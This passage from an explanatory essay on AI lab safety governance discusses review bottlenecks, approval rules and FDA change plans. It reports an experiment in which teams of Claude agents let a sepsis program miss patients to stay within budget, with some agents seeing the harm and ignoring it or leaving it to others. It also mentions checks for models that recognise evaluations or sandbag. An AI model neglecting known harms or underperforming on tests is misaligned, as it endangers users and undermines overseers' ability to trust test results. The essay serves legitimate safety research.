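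None of these studies settles whether weak ownership causes faults. A difficult component may have more bugs and also need more people to work on it. Faults can also lead to weak ownership. Engineers interviewed by Greiler and colleagues listed bug fixing among the reasons for it, along with code reorganisation and handovers between teams. Greiler and colleagues partly dealt with this problem by excluding bug fixes when they measured ownership, and including them made little difference. *Ownership in the Hands of Accountability at Brightsquid* (2023) summarises Bird and colleagues' finding that minor contributors to one component were often major contributors to a related one. Some of the faults may therefore have come from the connection between the two components. To isolate the effect of ownership, a company could assign owners to a random half of its weakly owned components and compare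 later faults in the two halves.

These researchers also measured something narrower than ownership of a safety decision. Making a large share of the changes to code suggests that an engineer knows it, but doesn't give that engineer the power to refuse a release or the duty to answer for one. Someone who reviews every change but writes none may be closer to an owner. Office managers discouraged strong individual ownership and let engineers work on many files, but made sure that an expert in the area knew about and approved each change.

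The Office engineers worried about files they were surprised to find different groups changing, but not about files they knew several people shared. Greiler and colleagues took this as a sign that shared ownership differs from no ownership, though counting changes alone can't distinguish the two. They recommended finding out why a file has no strong owner and, if accountability is unclear, naming someone who is told about every change but isn't necessarily the only person allowed to make one.

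Most of these results concern ordinary bugs. The result closest to safety comes from a study of the Linux operating system, cited by Greiler and colleagues, which found that files changed by more than nine developers were 16 times as likely to contain a security fault. A chatbot that encourages self-harm may have no bug, since every part can work as its engineers intended.

### A team of AI agents and a sepsis classifier

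Nobody seems to have randomly assigned safety work to different kinds of human team at a software company. Researchers have done this with AI agents, which can repeat the same project dozens of times. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared one agent working alone with a team of nine, a project manager and eight coders, on writing a program to detect sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The manager divided the project into eight modules, one for each coder. The coders shared a workspace but could not message one another. All nine agents in a team ran on the same Claude model.

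The program had to decide whether to treat or discharge each of 100 patients, 28 of whom had sepsis. Treatment cost $4,000, discharge cost $500, and a missed case was fatal. The agents had a safety goal of catching at least 95% of cases and a business goal of spending no more than $1,000 per patient on average. They could not meet both, because a program that kept to the budget could treat at most 14 patients and would miss at least half the cases. Even with perfect diagnoses, catching the 27 cases needed to meet the safety goal would cost an average of $1,445 per patient. The experiment therefore measured which goal the agents sacrificed.

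The safety score was the percentage of sepsis cases that the program caught. The researchers ran most combinations of model and team about 30 times. They repeated the comparison with a program that recommended news articles, where the safety score was the percentage of recommendations that were not misinformation.

| Model | Team minus single agent, sepsis (points) | Team minus single agent, news (points) |
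|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | −59 | −3 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | −36 | −17 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | −35 | −12 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | −5 | −15 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | −1 | −14 |

A drop of 59 points means missing 16 or 17 more of the 28 patients with sepsis. Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five models, had the largest gap on the sepsis task and the smallest on the news task. A developer who tested only one agent, or tested a team on only one task, could therefore badly misjudge how a team would behave on a different task.

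### What brought the agents' safety scores back up

Srinivasan and colleagues tried several ways of organising the team. In the most reliable arrangement, the manager wrote a safety specification for the whole system before dividing the work, and one coder became the safety lead, responsible for the finished system and free to edit any file. On the sepsis task, this brought teams up to about the level of a single agent on every model. On the news task, it brought them within a few points of that level on every model except Opus 4.6, where teams remained 8 points below. A safety lead without the specification was the next most reliable arrangement on the sepsis task, but its effect varied between models.

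Peer review did not reliably close the gap, whether the coders reviewed one another, the manager reviewed everything or each coder had a dedicated reviewer. It still failed when the reviewers had instructions to look for safety problems in the whole system. One possible reason is that a reviewer who receives one module may not yet have a complete program to test. The four chatbot teams would have had the same difficulty.

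Telling every coder that they were personally responsible for the safety of the whole system also failed to close the gap reliably, even though they were allowed to fix problems in one another's modules. Requiring them to report concerns to the manager did not reliably close it either. The safety lead's instructions were much the same, but only one agent received them. This is the study's strongest evidence that shared responsibility was part of the problem, because a lack of instructions or permission would not explain the difference in results.

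The researchers also tried to find out why teams failed. They had a separate model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, read the transcripts of each run and record whether any agent had tested the whole program on real data, noticed that it was missing patients, and tried to fix it. Teams could fail at any of these steps. In some runs, agents saw the harm but left it to someone else, argued that it didn't matter, or ignored it.

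Srinivasan and colleagues then used a mediation analysis, which estimates how much of an effect passes through an intermediate step. They measured how much better each arrangement did than the ordinary team, then compared runs that were alike in testing, noticing and fixing. If those steps explain the advantage, little of it should remain in that comparison. The table gives the sepsis results across all five models.

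| Arrangement | Advantage over ordinary team (points) | Advantage left after accounting for the three steps (points) | Share explained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 24.1 | 3.9 | 84% |
| Safety lead | 26.4 | 6.4 | 76% |
| Group chat | 12.5 | 3.2 | 74% |
| Safety document | 15.2 | 14.4 | 6% |
| Safety document and lead | 31.8 | 12.0 | 62% |

The safety lead seems to have worked largely by making sure someone tested and repaired the program. The document barely changed how often agents did this, but it probably made each coder more cautious, so that the program treated more patients. Caution alone can raise the score, since a program that treated everyone would catch every case, at a cost of $4,000 per patient.

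The researchers assigned the arrangements at random, so the comparison between them is causal. The explanation for the difference is less certain, because the researchers observed the testing and fixing but did not vary them experimentally. The model that labelled the transcripts also had access to each run's outcome, which could have influenced its labels, though it had to support every positive label with a quotation. On the news task, the three steps accounted for only 16% of the single agent's advantage, and that share was not statistically significant. Diffusion of responsibility is a good explanation for the sepsis result but leaves most of the news result unexplained.

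A third experiment had agents write consulting proposals, some for harmless clients and others for clients who wanted help with things like evading sanctions. Another Claude model judged the proposals. With Opus 4.1, teams wrote less ethical proposals than a single agent, but teams with an independent ethics lead wrote more ethical ones. Without an ethics lead, the gap between teams and single agents was smaller for most of the other models.

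### From AI agents to people

These results apply most directly to AI agents. Labs now have agents do much of their coding, and a lab that divides work on a safety filter among nine agents cannot assume that the team will be as careful as one agent was in testing. The study covers only Claude models, and agents from other companies may divide responsibility differently. The Anthropic Fellows Program supported the study.

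It is harder to draw conclusions about people. The agents were copies of one model, so they probably shared the same blind spots, whereas a human team may include a former nurse who would object to missing half the patients. A person who saw that the two goals conflicted could also go back to whoever had set them, but the agents had to finish the project by themselves. Developers also train agents to follow instructions closely, and Srinivasan and colleagues note that staying within an assigned task is often sensible for an agent. A coder that seems to be waiting for others to act may partly be following the manager's instructions.

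A human safety lead would also face pressures that the agent did not. The agent could rewrite another coder's module without risking a friendship or a promotion. A person with the same powers might have to tell eight colleagues that their finished work was unsafe, days before a launch that all their bonuses depended on.

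## When changes arrive faster than reviewers can check them

Even a safety lead who is willing to object needs time to find out whether a change is a problem. Suppose one person at the lab with the medical chatbot has to approve every change before it goes live, and needs 90 minutes to understand each one. That allows five changes in a 7.5-hour day. If colleagues and AI agents start sending 40 a day, each gets about 11 minutes. The approver can still refuse any of them, but can't learn enough in that time to know which ones to refuse.

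An approver in this position will probably check something quicker to read than the change itself, such as the automated test results. The log would then show 40 approvals in the same form as when there were five.

### Authority without capacity

Romanchuk and Bondar published a model of this problem in January 2026. They define authority as the formal right to initiate a decision whose result is irreversible or binding, held by someone the organisation recognises as the decision-maker. Someone can have authority without understanding the decision. They define capacity as the ability to understand a decision's inputs, effects and plausible failures in the time available, well enough to justify taking responsibility for it. An expert can lack capacity because she has too little time or can't see the code.

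A decision *D* falls into a "responsibility vacuum" if it meets this condition, where *E* stands for any person or body:

Occurred(*D*) ∧ ∀*E*: ¬(Authority(*E*, *D*) ∧ Capacity(*E*, *D*))

The formula means that someone carried out the decision but nobody had both authority and capacity for it. It does not include the duty to answer for the result. The research director in the first invented case about the medical chatbot had both authority and capacity, so there was no responsibility vacuum. The decision still had no owner, because no one would ever ask her about it.

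The model compares *G*, the rate at which decisions needing approval arrive, with *H*, the rate at which an approver can meaningfully check them. In the example, *G* is 40 a day and *H* is 5. When *G* is no greater than *H*, the approver can understand every decision. Romanchuk and Bondar place the breaking point at *G* = *τH*, where *τ* depends on the complexity of the decisions, the approver's skill and the tools. If our approver could hurry and still understand a change in 60 minutes, they could check 7.5 a day, and *τ* would be 1.5.

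Above that point, in their account, approval stops being based on understanding altogether and becomes a ritual. This break seems too sudden. The approver could read five changes properly and approve the other 35 without doing so, and would still understand those five. Or the approver could leave 35 changes for the next day. The sharp break occurs only if the approver divides the day evenly among all 40.

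The model also assumes that every change needs its own human approval, that nobody is responsible for a batch of changes as a whole, and that the organisation puts speed ahead of careful checking. It applies only to decisions that are irreversible or would have serious consequences if wrong. Small updates can meet this condition even though a lab can withdraw most of them, because withdrawing an update does not undo its effects, such as a dose someone has already taken on the AI's advice.

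Romanchuk and Bondar argue that better tools and training can move the breaking point but never remove it, because for any fixed review capacity *H*, there is some rate of changes *G* that exceeds it. That is true, but a particular lab can learn little from it without knowing its own *G* and *H*. Romanchuk and Bondar measured neither, and their examples are schematic.

### How extra tests can weaken a review

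The model's most surprising claim is that adding automated checks can widen the gap between approval and understanding. Companies often respond to a failure by adding more checks to continuous integration (CI), which runs them whenever someone changes the code. Romanchuk and Bondar think the extra checks give the approver more results to look at but no more time, so the approver turns to the evidence that is quickest to check and reads less of the change. Eventually the team may stop expecting anyone to read it, and *H* itself falls.

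After an accident, the approver can point out that the tests passed, but those tests may have relied on an agent's report that it had finished the job. Nobody in this process both authorised the change and understood it.

Suppose, as an invented example, that an 11-minute review catches 20% of faulty changes. The lab then adds automated tests that catch 60% of the faults of the kinds they cover and none of the others. The test results reassure the approver, who then catches only 10% of the remaining faults.

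| Kind of fault | Missed without the tests | Missed with the tests |
|---|---|---|
| Covered by the tests | 80 in 100 | 36 in 100 |
| Not covered by the tests | 80 in 100 | 90 in 100 |

With these numbers, the tests reduce the total number of missed faults if they cover the kinds that make up at least 19% of all faults. So Romanchuk and Bondar could be right about the approver even if the product gets safer overall. However, more of the harms that nobody has written a test for would get through.

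The GPT-4o update of April 2025 fits part of this pattern. No deployment test covered sycophancy, and OpenAI relied on good test results and user ratings despite its testers' unease. But the problem was not obviously caused by too many changes, since OpenAI had released only five major updates to the model in a year.

### What studies of code review found

For decades, researchers have studied how engineers review one another's changes, and their results provide some of the numbers the model lacks. *Modern Code Review* (Sadowski, Söderberg and colleagues, 2018) examined nine million reviewed changes at Google. The median developer reviewed about four changes a week and spent 2.6 hours doing so, or very roughly 40 minutes a change. The median change was 24 lines long, and most had a single reviewer. Our approver would face as many changes in one day as that developer reviewed in ten weeks.

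Whether 11 minutes is enough depends heavily on the size of the change. In *Best Kept Secrets of Peer Code Review* (2006), Jason Cohen of SmartBear, a company that sells review software, analysed 2,500 reviews at Cisco. When reviewers went faster than 450 lines an hour, they found fewer defects per line than average in 87% of cases. An approver who spends 11 minutes on 24 lines is reading about 130 lines an hour, well below that rate, but one who spends 11 minutes on 1,000 lines is reading over 5,000 an hour. Cohen also advised reviewers to stop after 60 to 90 minutes because they tire, but our approver has to keep going all day.

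Small changes are easier to read in full, but reading every line is not always enough. The Claude Code bug that passed several reviews in 2026 involved an interaction between several systems, so a reviewer could have understood the change itself and still missed the fault.

It is less certain that careful review reduces faults in the finished product. In *The Impact of Code Review Coverage and Code Review Participation on Software Quality*, McIntosh, Kamei and colleagues (2014) studied three open-source projects and estimated that low participation in reviews, which includes approving changes without discussion, was associated with up to five additional defects in a component after release. In *Do Code Review Measures Explain the Incidence of Post-Release Defects?*, Krutauz, Dey and colleagues (2020) reanalysed data from one of those projects and added Google Chrome. They found the relationship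 very unstable, and models that ignored review fitted the data at least as well as models that included it.

Bacchelli and Bird (2013) sorted review comments at Microsoft for *Expectations, Outcomes, and Challenges of Modern Code Review* and found that only about one in seven concerned a defect. Reviews also spread knowledge of the code and led to better solutions. Reviewers may therefore spend much of their effort on things other than finding defects. If so, a hurried review may miss fewer bugs than we would expect but still leave the company with nobody who understands the change, which is bad for ownership even when the code works.

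Adding reviewers helps only up to a point. Rigby and Bird concluded in *Convergent Contemporary Software Peer Review Practices* (2013) that two reviewers find an optimal number of defects. Eight approvers would have enough time to understand our 40 changes if each took five, but they would still have only 11 minutes per change if each reviewed all 40.

### Queues and rubber stamps

When *G* exceeds *H*, changes can also wait for review. Hale (2026), in *AI agents are great at writing new code*, calls reviewing the next bottleneck now that AI has made writing code faster. The Harvard economists Fiona Chen and James Stratton conducted the largest study of the subject, using 445 million work events from 720,542 engineers at 655 firms between January 2021 and August 2026. Woodruff (2026), in *Code Review Is the Bottleneck. That's the Good News*, says the study supports his view that developers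 now produce code faster than they can read it, but also proved one of his claims wrong.

A bottleneck in review is some evidence against the model, because changes would not pile up if approvers were approving everything without checking it. A queue suggests that at least some reviewers are still taking the time they need, and that the company is tolerating the delay. But it is weak evidence of good review, because a change can wait three days for a reviewer who then spends two minutes on it.

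Review can also work well when the number of changes is small. For *Optimizing a 200,000-line Python codebase overnight with Gemini 4 Argon*, Weale, Yang and Biernat (2026) left Google's model running for 11 hours on a library for building AI agents, which had nearly 17,000 unit tests. The reviewers accepted two of the model's optimisations and rejected four, so they did more than confirm test results. But this was a demonstration for a product launch, and the reviewers had good reason to check six changes carefully. They might have accepted more of them at a company where agents submit 40 changes a day.

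### What AI reviewers add

An approver could also have an AI model read each change first. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (2024), McAleese and colleagues at OpenAI trained a model to criticise code and found that it caught more bugs than contractors paid to review the same code. The model also reported bugs that did not exist, but people working with it made fewer false reports than it did alone and caught about as many bugs. Models have improved a great deal since then, as Opus 4.7 showed when it found the Claude Code bug.

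If a good AI review let our approver understand a change in 30 minutes instead of 90, *H* would rise from 5 to 15 a day. The lab would then need three approvers instead of eight for its 40 changes. *G* can rise again, as Romanchuk and Bondar would reply, but a lab also chooses how many changes to accept.

An AI reviewer adds more capacity when it explains that a particular line could double a dose, which the approver can check, than when it only marks the change as safe, which the approver has to take on trust. It may also miss the same problems as the agent that wrote the change, especially if both run on the same model. Peer review did not reliably restore safety in the teams of Claude agents that Srinivasan and colleagues studied.

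Some checks still seem to need a person. METR (2025) looked at 18 real tasks from two large open-source projects. Agents from early 2025 often wrote working code that developers could not easily use as it was, because of problems with test coverage, formatting or general quality. METR concluded that automatic scoring may overstate how well agents do in practice. Those agents are old now, but newer ones could easily produce work that passes tests and is unacceptable in other ways. The Decoder's *AI coding agents can modernize research software* describes a 2026 field report from OpenAI and academic partners in which agents updated and sped up old scientific programs. Much of the work shifted from writing code to verifying results, and the agents could not judge whether the science was right.

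### How much of the labs' code AI writes

Google said in April 2026 that AI generated 75% of its new production code, up from 50% the previous autumn, and that engineers approved this code (Blake, 2026, *AI Coding Writes 75% of Google Code but Fails Security*). The headline is misleading because the security result comes from a 2025 study by the company Veracode of AI-generated code in general. The Google figure also doesn't show how carefully engineers read the code they approved.

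Google DeepMind's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (October 2026) found no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI research, and concluded that AI was automating some parts of the work while humans remained involved. Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026) reported that about 88% of code changes still needed a human to steer or contribute. Someone who steers a change while an agent writes it should understand it better than someone who sees only the finished version. But "contribute" could mean very little, and the figure doesn't show who approved the other 12%.

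Google DeepMind's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, put more emphasis on speed in November. The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026) reported that he called AI's help in building its successors a major factor in the lab's growing capabilities. Google had launched four Gemini 4 models by then, so its reviewers may have more to review even if AI has not sped up research as a whole.

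OpenAI has published the most detailed figures. According to *Research acceleration* (2026), published in September, its research organisation was using 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday by mid-August. With eight-hour days, that is nearly 25 hours of agent work per human workday, so a researcher who did nothing but check it would have about 19 minutes for each hour of agent work. At that time, the median researcher was using more than $600 of AI a day at list prices. OpenAI's November follow-up, also called *Research acceleration* (2026), put the October figure at $2,400. Some of the increase may reflect more expensive models, so the amount of work to check did not necessarily quadruple.

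Agents often still need help. *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (EconoTimes, 2026) reported that in October agents completed without human intervention an estimated 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the estimated share rose from 13% to 35%. In the September report, an AI classifier judged whether agents had succeeded, so even measuring how well agents work depends on AI review.

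The averages don't show how much agents' performance varies by task, which matters for releases. In *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, Udinmwen (2026) reported that agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs but failed at 75% of those that involved writing complex code for running models. Monitoring is a form of checking, so agents already add to the lab's capacity to check. The code for running models is closer to what users encounter, so an approver has more reason to read it.

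None of these figures measures *G* or *H* for safety decisions. Most of the code probably has little effect on safety, and neither company reports how long a person spends on each approval. The figures make it plausible that some reviewers at the labs are past the breaking point, which is a much weaker conclusion than Romanchuk and Bondar's.

Slowing the flow of changes is one suggested remedy, but it may only move the work elsewhere. In August 2026, OpenAI restricted training and experiments on its Astra model after finding signs of critical cyber capability. Astra-class models used 59% less computing power the following week, but other models used about 85% of what was freed. The restriction probably reduced the riskiest work, but a reviewer responsible for all the models might have had nearly as much to check as before.

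### Safety testing at a faster pace

A lab's safety evaluators can fall behind just as its code reviewers can. OpenAI wrote in *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) that advances in reasoning let it improve models more often, sometimes without a major new training run. It said it had built a growing set of automated "scalable evaluations" to keep up, and would continue to run expert-led "deep dives" to check that the automated tests measured the right things.

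Automated tests help here because once experts have found a danger, they can turn it into a test that runs on every later model in hours, without becoming less thorough through repetition. The deep dives answer part of Romanchuk and Bondar's objection, since they are meant to check whether the tests are sufficient.

The combination works only if the deep dives happen often enough. Suppose a lab releases an update every two weeks and its experts need six weeks for a deep dive on one. If they begin when the first update goes out, the lab will have released three more by the time they finish. The experts can still improve the tests for later updates, but their findings will come too late to affect the decision to release the one they studied. OpenAI did not say how often it would run deep dives or who could hold a release until one was complete.

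Automated tests may also become less reliable if models learn to recognise them. Google's report on Gemini 4 Argon has a section on whether the model was aware of being evaluated or deliberately underperformed in tests for chemical, biological and similar dangers. An approver who sees only the score could not tell whether either had happened.

OpenAI published its update four days after Semafor's *OpenAI slashes time given to safety testing as it races to innovate* (2025) summarised a Financial Times investigation, which reported that OpenAI had cut safety testing from months to days. City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in 'reckless' AI push* adds that some testers had less than a week, compared with six months for GPT-4. It quotes a current tester who thought the company should be more cautious, "not less". One person who had worked on GPT-4 told the Financial Times that testers found some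 of its dangerous capabilities only two months into testing. Automated tests could now check for those capabilities within a week, but testers would still need time to find new ones.

*OpenAI Prioritizes Speed Over Safety in AI Race* notes another complaint, that testers often worked on earlier versions of a model instead of the final one. Whoever approved the release would then have had good information about a slightly different model. OpenAI told the Financial Times that the versions it tested were basically identical to those it launched. That may be true of dangerous knowledge, which probably changes little in the last stage of training. It is less reassuring about behaviour, because a few late adjustments noticeably changed how GPT-4o behaved.

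OpenAI also attributed the shorter testing times to efficiency, including automation. A spokesperson later asked about the report pointed to the updated framework. The efficiency argument is reasonable if the automated tests find what the longer process would have found. The company could have supported it by running both on the same model and publishing the difference, but there seems to be no such public comparison.

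### Testing time in 2026

The labs don't appear to publish how long testers had with each model, so there are no 2026 figures to compare with those in the Financial Times report. The dates of some decisions give a partial picture. OpenAI had preliminary evidence of Astra's critical cyber capability on August 7 and released GPT-6 Astra on September 3, so it had 27 days to study that danger and prepare safeguards. It had also paused reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks after the Hugging Face break-in, while it tested and strengthened its research systems. Its internal tests of GPT-6.1 Astra were thorough enough that it stopped the launch.

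OpenAI also says it now requires stronger evidence of aligned behaviour throughout training. If so, the number of days between finishing a model and launching it has become a poor measure of how much it was tested, because some testing happens earlier. Early tests still carry the risk that the model changes afterwards.

Other dates suggest a heavy load. OpenAI published four safety reports in six weeks that autumn, or one every ten or eleven days. Different teams may have worked on them in parallel, and some of the models were closely related, so this rate measures how often results reached the people who approve releases, not how long testing took.

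The load still looks manageable for those people. Google's report on Gemini 4 Argon is more than 90 pages long. At two minutes a page, an executive could read it in a little over three hours, and could read four such reports in two working days. Judging the evidence would take longer, but a chief executive's delegate with no other duties could probably do it. *G* is therefore unlikely to exceed *H* for the large releases that come with a safety report. The approver with 40 changes and 11 minutes for each is more likely to be several levels further down, working on code, prompts and settings that may never appear in a safety report.

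## Ways to keep one owner across many releases

An approver who gets 40 changes a day and has 11 minutes for each can't really own any of them. But a lab can assign ownership of something that lasts longer than a change. For example, someone could be responsible for making sure the finished product never recommends a dangerous dose, however many changes arrive. Engineers and regulators in older industries have developed several methods that could help. Hardly anyone seems to have tested them at an AI lab, so most of the evidence comes from those industries, from simulations or from argument.

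### Owning a property

The lab with the medical chatbot could make one person, say a pharmacist on its staff, the owner of safe dosing. Before each release, she would get test results for the candidate with all its changes included, and she could hold the release if the results were bad. She wouldn't need to understand every line of code. She would keep this job after a sprint ended and the engineers who had shortened the chatbot's answers moved on to other work. Before she left, the lab would have to appoint a successor, or safe dosing could end up with no owner.

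When each team tests its own change, nobody tests the changes together. Putting one owner in charge of the whole program's safety fixes this. The closest test of this is Srinivasan and colleagues' experiment with AI agents, in which putting one agent in charge of the whole program's safety worked better than telling every agent to take charge of it. Nobody seems to have run the same experiment with people.

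The main drawback of giving each safety property its own owner is that a lab needs several owners, and they will sometimes disagree. The owner of safe dosing may want a warning in every answer, while the owner of conversations about self-harm may think that warnings make the crisis line number harder to find. A workable rule lets any of these owners hold a release and only one named executive overrule them, in which case the executive owns that decision. But every extra person who can hold a release makes delay more likely, and a harm that isn't on anyone's list still has no owner.

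### Mapping who does what

Ryan and colleagues developed their role-responsibility model partly to find tasks that nobody is responsible for. Each entry links an actor (a person, an organisation or an AI system) to an occurrence (a decision, an action or an omission). A team of specialists lists everyone who operates the system and what they produce or rely on, then works back to the people who developed it. The team draws the links as a diagram, which also shows who uses whose work and who is subordinate to whom.

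The specialists then check the diagram against a list of prompts adapted from methods for analysing industrial hazards. They ask whether any task is missing, incomplete, duplicated, badly timed, done incorrectly or assigned to the wrong person, and whether anyone has too much to do. At the chatbot lab, checking for missing tasks should lead someone to ask who tests the four teams' changes together. Checking the timing should lead them to ask whether the pharmacist gets the results before or after the release. Checking workloads should show that the approver with 40 changes has too much to do.

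Ryan and colleagues tried the method on a tool they were developing, which predicts whether a patient with diabetes is at high risk of a complication such as a heart attack in the next six months. They found some missing tasks, including checking the software tools used to build the predictor. They also noticed that many of their safeguards relied on the clinician to catch the tool's mistakes, which could overload the clinician and lengthen consultations.

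That result is useful, but the method's inventors were examining their own project, and they accept that they still need to show that the method prevents real safety problems. Their other example analyzed a fatal crash involving an Uber test car in hindsight. The diagram shows Uber's self-driving unit as a single actor because public documents did not name the individuals. Outsiders mapping a frontier lab would have the same difficulty, so the people who work there would have to draw the diagram.

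### Comparing each version with a fixed one

The owner of a property needs something to compare each release with. Drug approval shows why the choice of comparison matters. If each new drug only has to be "not much worse" than the last one approved, a series of approvals can end with a drug that is much worse than the first, a problem medical statisticians call bio-creep.

*Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device* (Feng, Emerson and Simon, 2019) simulates a company that repeatedly proposes new versions of its diagnostic software and an automatic rule that approves or rejects each one. To pass, a version must be better than the reference version on either sensitivity (the share of sick people the software identifies) or specificity (the share of healthy people it clears), and no more than five percentage points worse on the other.

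In one simulation, each proposal was 2.5 points worse on one measure and 1.25 points better on the other, and the measure that got worse alternated with each step. Every step met the rule, but two consecutive steps made both measures worse. In a second, the proposals improved for a while and then alternated between decline and recovery. In a third, the company kept retraining the same kind of model on more data, so most proposals were real improvements.

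| Approval rule | Slow decline: final sensitivity | Gains, then ups and downs: final sensitivity | More data each time: average sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never update | 78.8% | 69.7% | 57.4% |
| Approve everything | No better than chance | 71.1% | 92.2% |
| Compare with the last approved version | 71.5% | 80.1% | 84.0% |
| Compare with the first version | 77.9% | 74.9% | 84.5% |
| Compare with every approved version | 77.8% | 79.9% | 82.5% |

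A lab that compares each version only with the last one can lose seven points without approving any version that looks bad. Comparing only with the first version prevents that, but once the model has improved by ten points, a new version can lose half that gain and still pass. The rule in the bottom row avoids both problems. The lab tests a candidate against the approved versions from oldest to newest and stops at the first failure. The rule also limits the expected number of bad approvals over any 15 rounds.

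The last column shows that when most updates are good, waiting for evidence keeps a better version from patients for a while, although every rule that allowed updates ended up at about 95% sensitivity. Most of the resulting loss comes from requiring tests at all, and adding the comparison with older versions increases it by only another point or two.

The rule is much less reliable when conditions change. In a simulation where the better of two versions kept switching over time, the rule did worse on average than never updating (68.7% against 71.2%). A follow-up paper, *Learning how to approve updates to machine learning algorithms in non-stationary settings* (2020), starts from this weakness, since the original guarantee assumes that the data come from the same source throughout. People's questions to a chatbot change with the news, the season and the chatbot's abilities. Feng and colleagues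 also concede that their rules can't control errors indefinitely without giving up much of the benefit of updating. They suggest, as one remedy, that human experts do a thorough review every couple of years and an automatic rule handle updates in between. A chatbot that changes every fortnight would probably need more frequent reviews.

### Approvals that run out

A baseline doesn't help if people keep relying on an approval given for something else. For example, the committee that approved the code for the medical chatbot's dose function did not address who could use it. A decision record can prevent this by listing what the approval covers, who gave it, what evidence they saw and when it ends.

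An entry might record that on April 20, the owner of safe dosing approved the dose function for a pilot with 500 adult volunteers, with a pharmacist checking every suggestion. She had seen the results of 5,000 test questions and one tester's objection about patients with kidney disease. The approval ends on May 31, or earlier if the lab replaces the model. If an executive had overruled her, the entry would give that person's name and reason instead. In its Preparedness Framework, OpenAI does not promise to record either.

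Software can enforce the end date by turning the function off, much like the "time bombs" that a few developers attach to feature flags. Turning off a safeguard this way would be dangerous. If the approval for a filter that blocks fatal doses expires over a holiday weekend, the filter should stay on and someone should get an alert.

Expiry dates also create work. If the lab has 300 approvals in force and each lasts six months, about 2.3 come up for renewal every working day. An approver who can properly assess five decisions a day would spend nearly half her time on renewals, and she might start granting them without review. It makes sense to keep short approvals for risky functions and let the rest stand until something relevant changes.

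The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) already enforces part of this for medical devices. Manufacturers must review and approve design changes and keep a record of the changes and approvals, according to the agency's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025). There seems to be no study of whether such records make products safer, but they make it much easier to find out afterwards who approved what, which matters for the duty to answer.

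### The FDA's predetermined change control plans

That guidance mainly describes a way to approve changes before anyone makes them. Ordinarily, a company has to make a new submission to the FDA before changing an AI medical device in a way that could significantly affect its safety or effectiveness. Under a law passed in December 2022, the company can instead submit a predetermined change control plan along with the device. If the FDA authorises both, the company can make the planned changes without asking again. The plan has three parts.

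The description of modifications lists the specific changes, how often the company expects to make them, and whether they will happen automatically. The FDA wants this list to be short. The modification protocol explains how the company will collect data, retrain the model, test it, and tell users about the change. It sets the pass marks in advance and should compare each new version with both the original device and the last modified version. In the simulations, using both comparisons protects against both kinds of loss. If a version fails and the company can't fix the problem, the company has to record the failure and drop the change. The impact assessment covers the risks of each change, how one change affects another, and, according to FDA slides explaining the guidance, the cumulative effect of making them all.

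The FDA gives a hypothetical example of software that monitors intensive care patients and sounds an alarm when they become unstable. The plan for this software allows the company to retrain the model to reduce false alarms, provided that it still detects nearly as many emergencies as the original device. A retrained version that meets those conditions needs no new submission. If the retrained model can also predict instability before it starts, and the company wants to offer this as a feature, it does need a new submission, because the plan contained no method for testing predictions. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework also specifically addresses unexpected gains in capability, but the FDA's version is easier to apply because it depends only on whether the plan lists the change, not on whether anyone expected it.

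Even a listed change can fall outside the plan. In another of the FDA's examples, a company makes a planned improvement to software that recommends ventilator settings, but has to judge the results against a different standard from the one in its protocol. The company would need a new submission even if the software really had improved. A company would also need one to sell a tool for doctors directly to patients. Departing from the plan generally makes the device illegal to sell, and the agency can seize it. Changing the plan usually requires a new submission too, so a company can't simply expand the list when it wants to release something.

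Under this plan, the company and the regulator decide which kinds of update need review before there is a finished update that anyone wants to release. This keeps an engineer from deciding, perhaps without noticing, that an update is too routine for review. The plan does not necessarily say who at the company decides whether a particular change needs review, so it works best alongside a named owner.

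Fibresolve, a program that helps doctors diagnose a scarring lung disease from CT scans, has been through the process. *Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System for the Non-Invasive Diagnosis* (Tahamtani-Omran, Kalra and colleagues, 2026) compared its second version with the one the FDA had authorised, using the same 300 patients. The new version also considers a patient's age, sex and lung capacity. It correctly identified 37 of the 83 people with the disease, three more than the original, and correctly ruled out the disease in 88.0% of the patients without it, up from 86.6%. Those gains could be due to chance, but the plan only required the new version to be no more than ten percentage points worse, and it passed easily.

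Ten points is a wide margin for software that finds 41% of cases. The update was compared with the authorised version and the original pass marks still applied, so later updates could not each lose another ten points. Testing every update on the same 300 patients would be riskier, because after enough updates the company might choose versions that happened to suit those patients. Feng and colleagues avoided this in their simulations by testing on newly collected data. Some of Fibresolve's evaluators work for the company that makes it, and one update is weak evidence of how the method would handle 20.

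*Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices* (Eglovitch, 2026) reports that only 43 of the 794 AI devices the FDA authorised from 2023 to 2025 had one of these plans. The researchers who counted them thought there must be barriers that nobody had identified. Some manufacturers may also not intend to change their software often enough to make a plan worthwhile.

### Change plans for general-purpose models

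A medical device has an intended use, and every change in its plan must stay within that use. A general-purpose chatbot has no such limit, since people use it to write code, discuss their marriages and ask about medicines. The FDA can also judge a diagnostic program largely on a few measures such as sensitivity, while a chatbot could hold steady on 50 measures and still get worse in a way nobody had thought to measure.

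Labs also make much bigger changes. *Regulatory and scientific frameworks for AI-driven biosensor technologies in antimicrobial resistance monitoring* stresses that an FDA plan does not permit "unrestricted model replacement", which is more or less what a lab does when it moves its users from one model to the next. So a plan couldn't cover a launch like GPT-5, but it might cover many of the smaller updates between launches.

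The European Union's AI Act has a similar idea for high-risk systems. According to *Governing medical AI under the EU AI Act*, a provider can define future changes during the first assessment and then make them without a new one, but the law does not specify how detailed the definition must be. A lab that listed "improvements to the model's behaviour" could then make nearly any change without another assessment.

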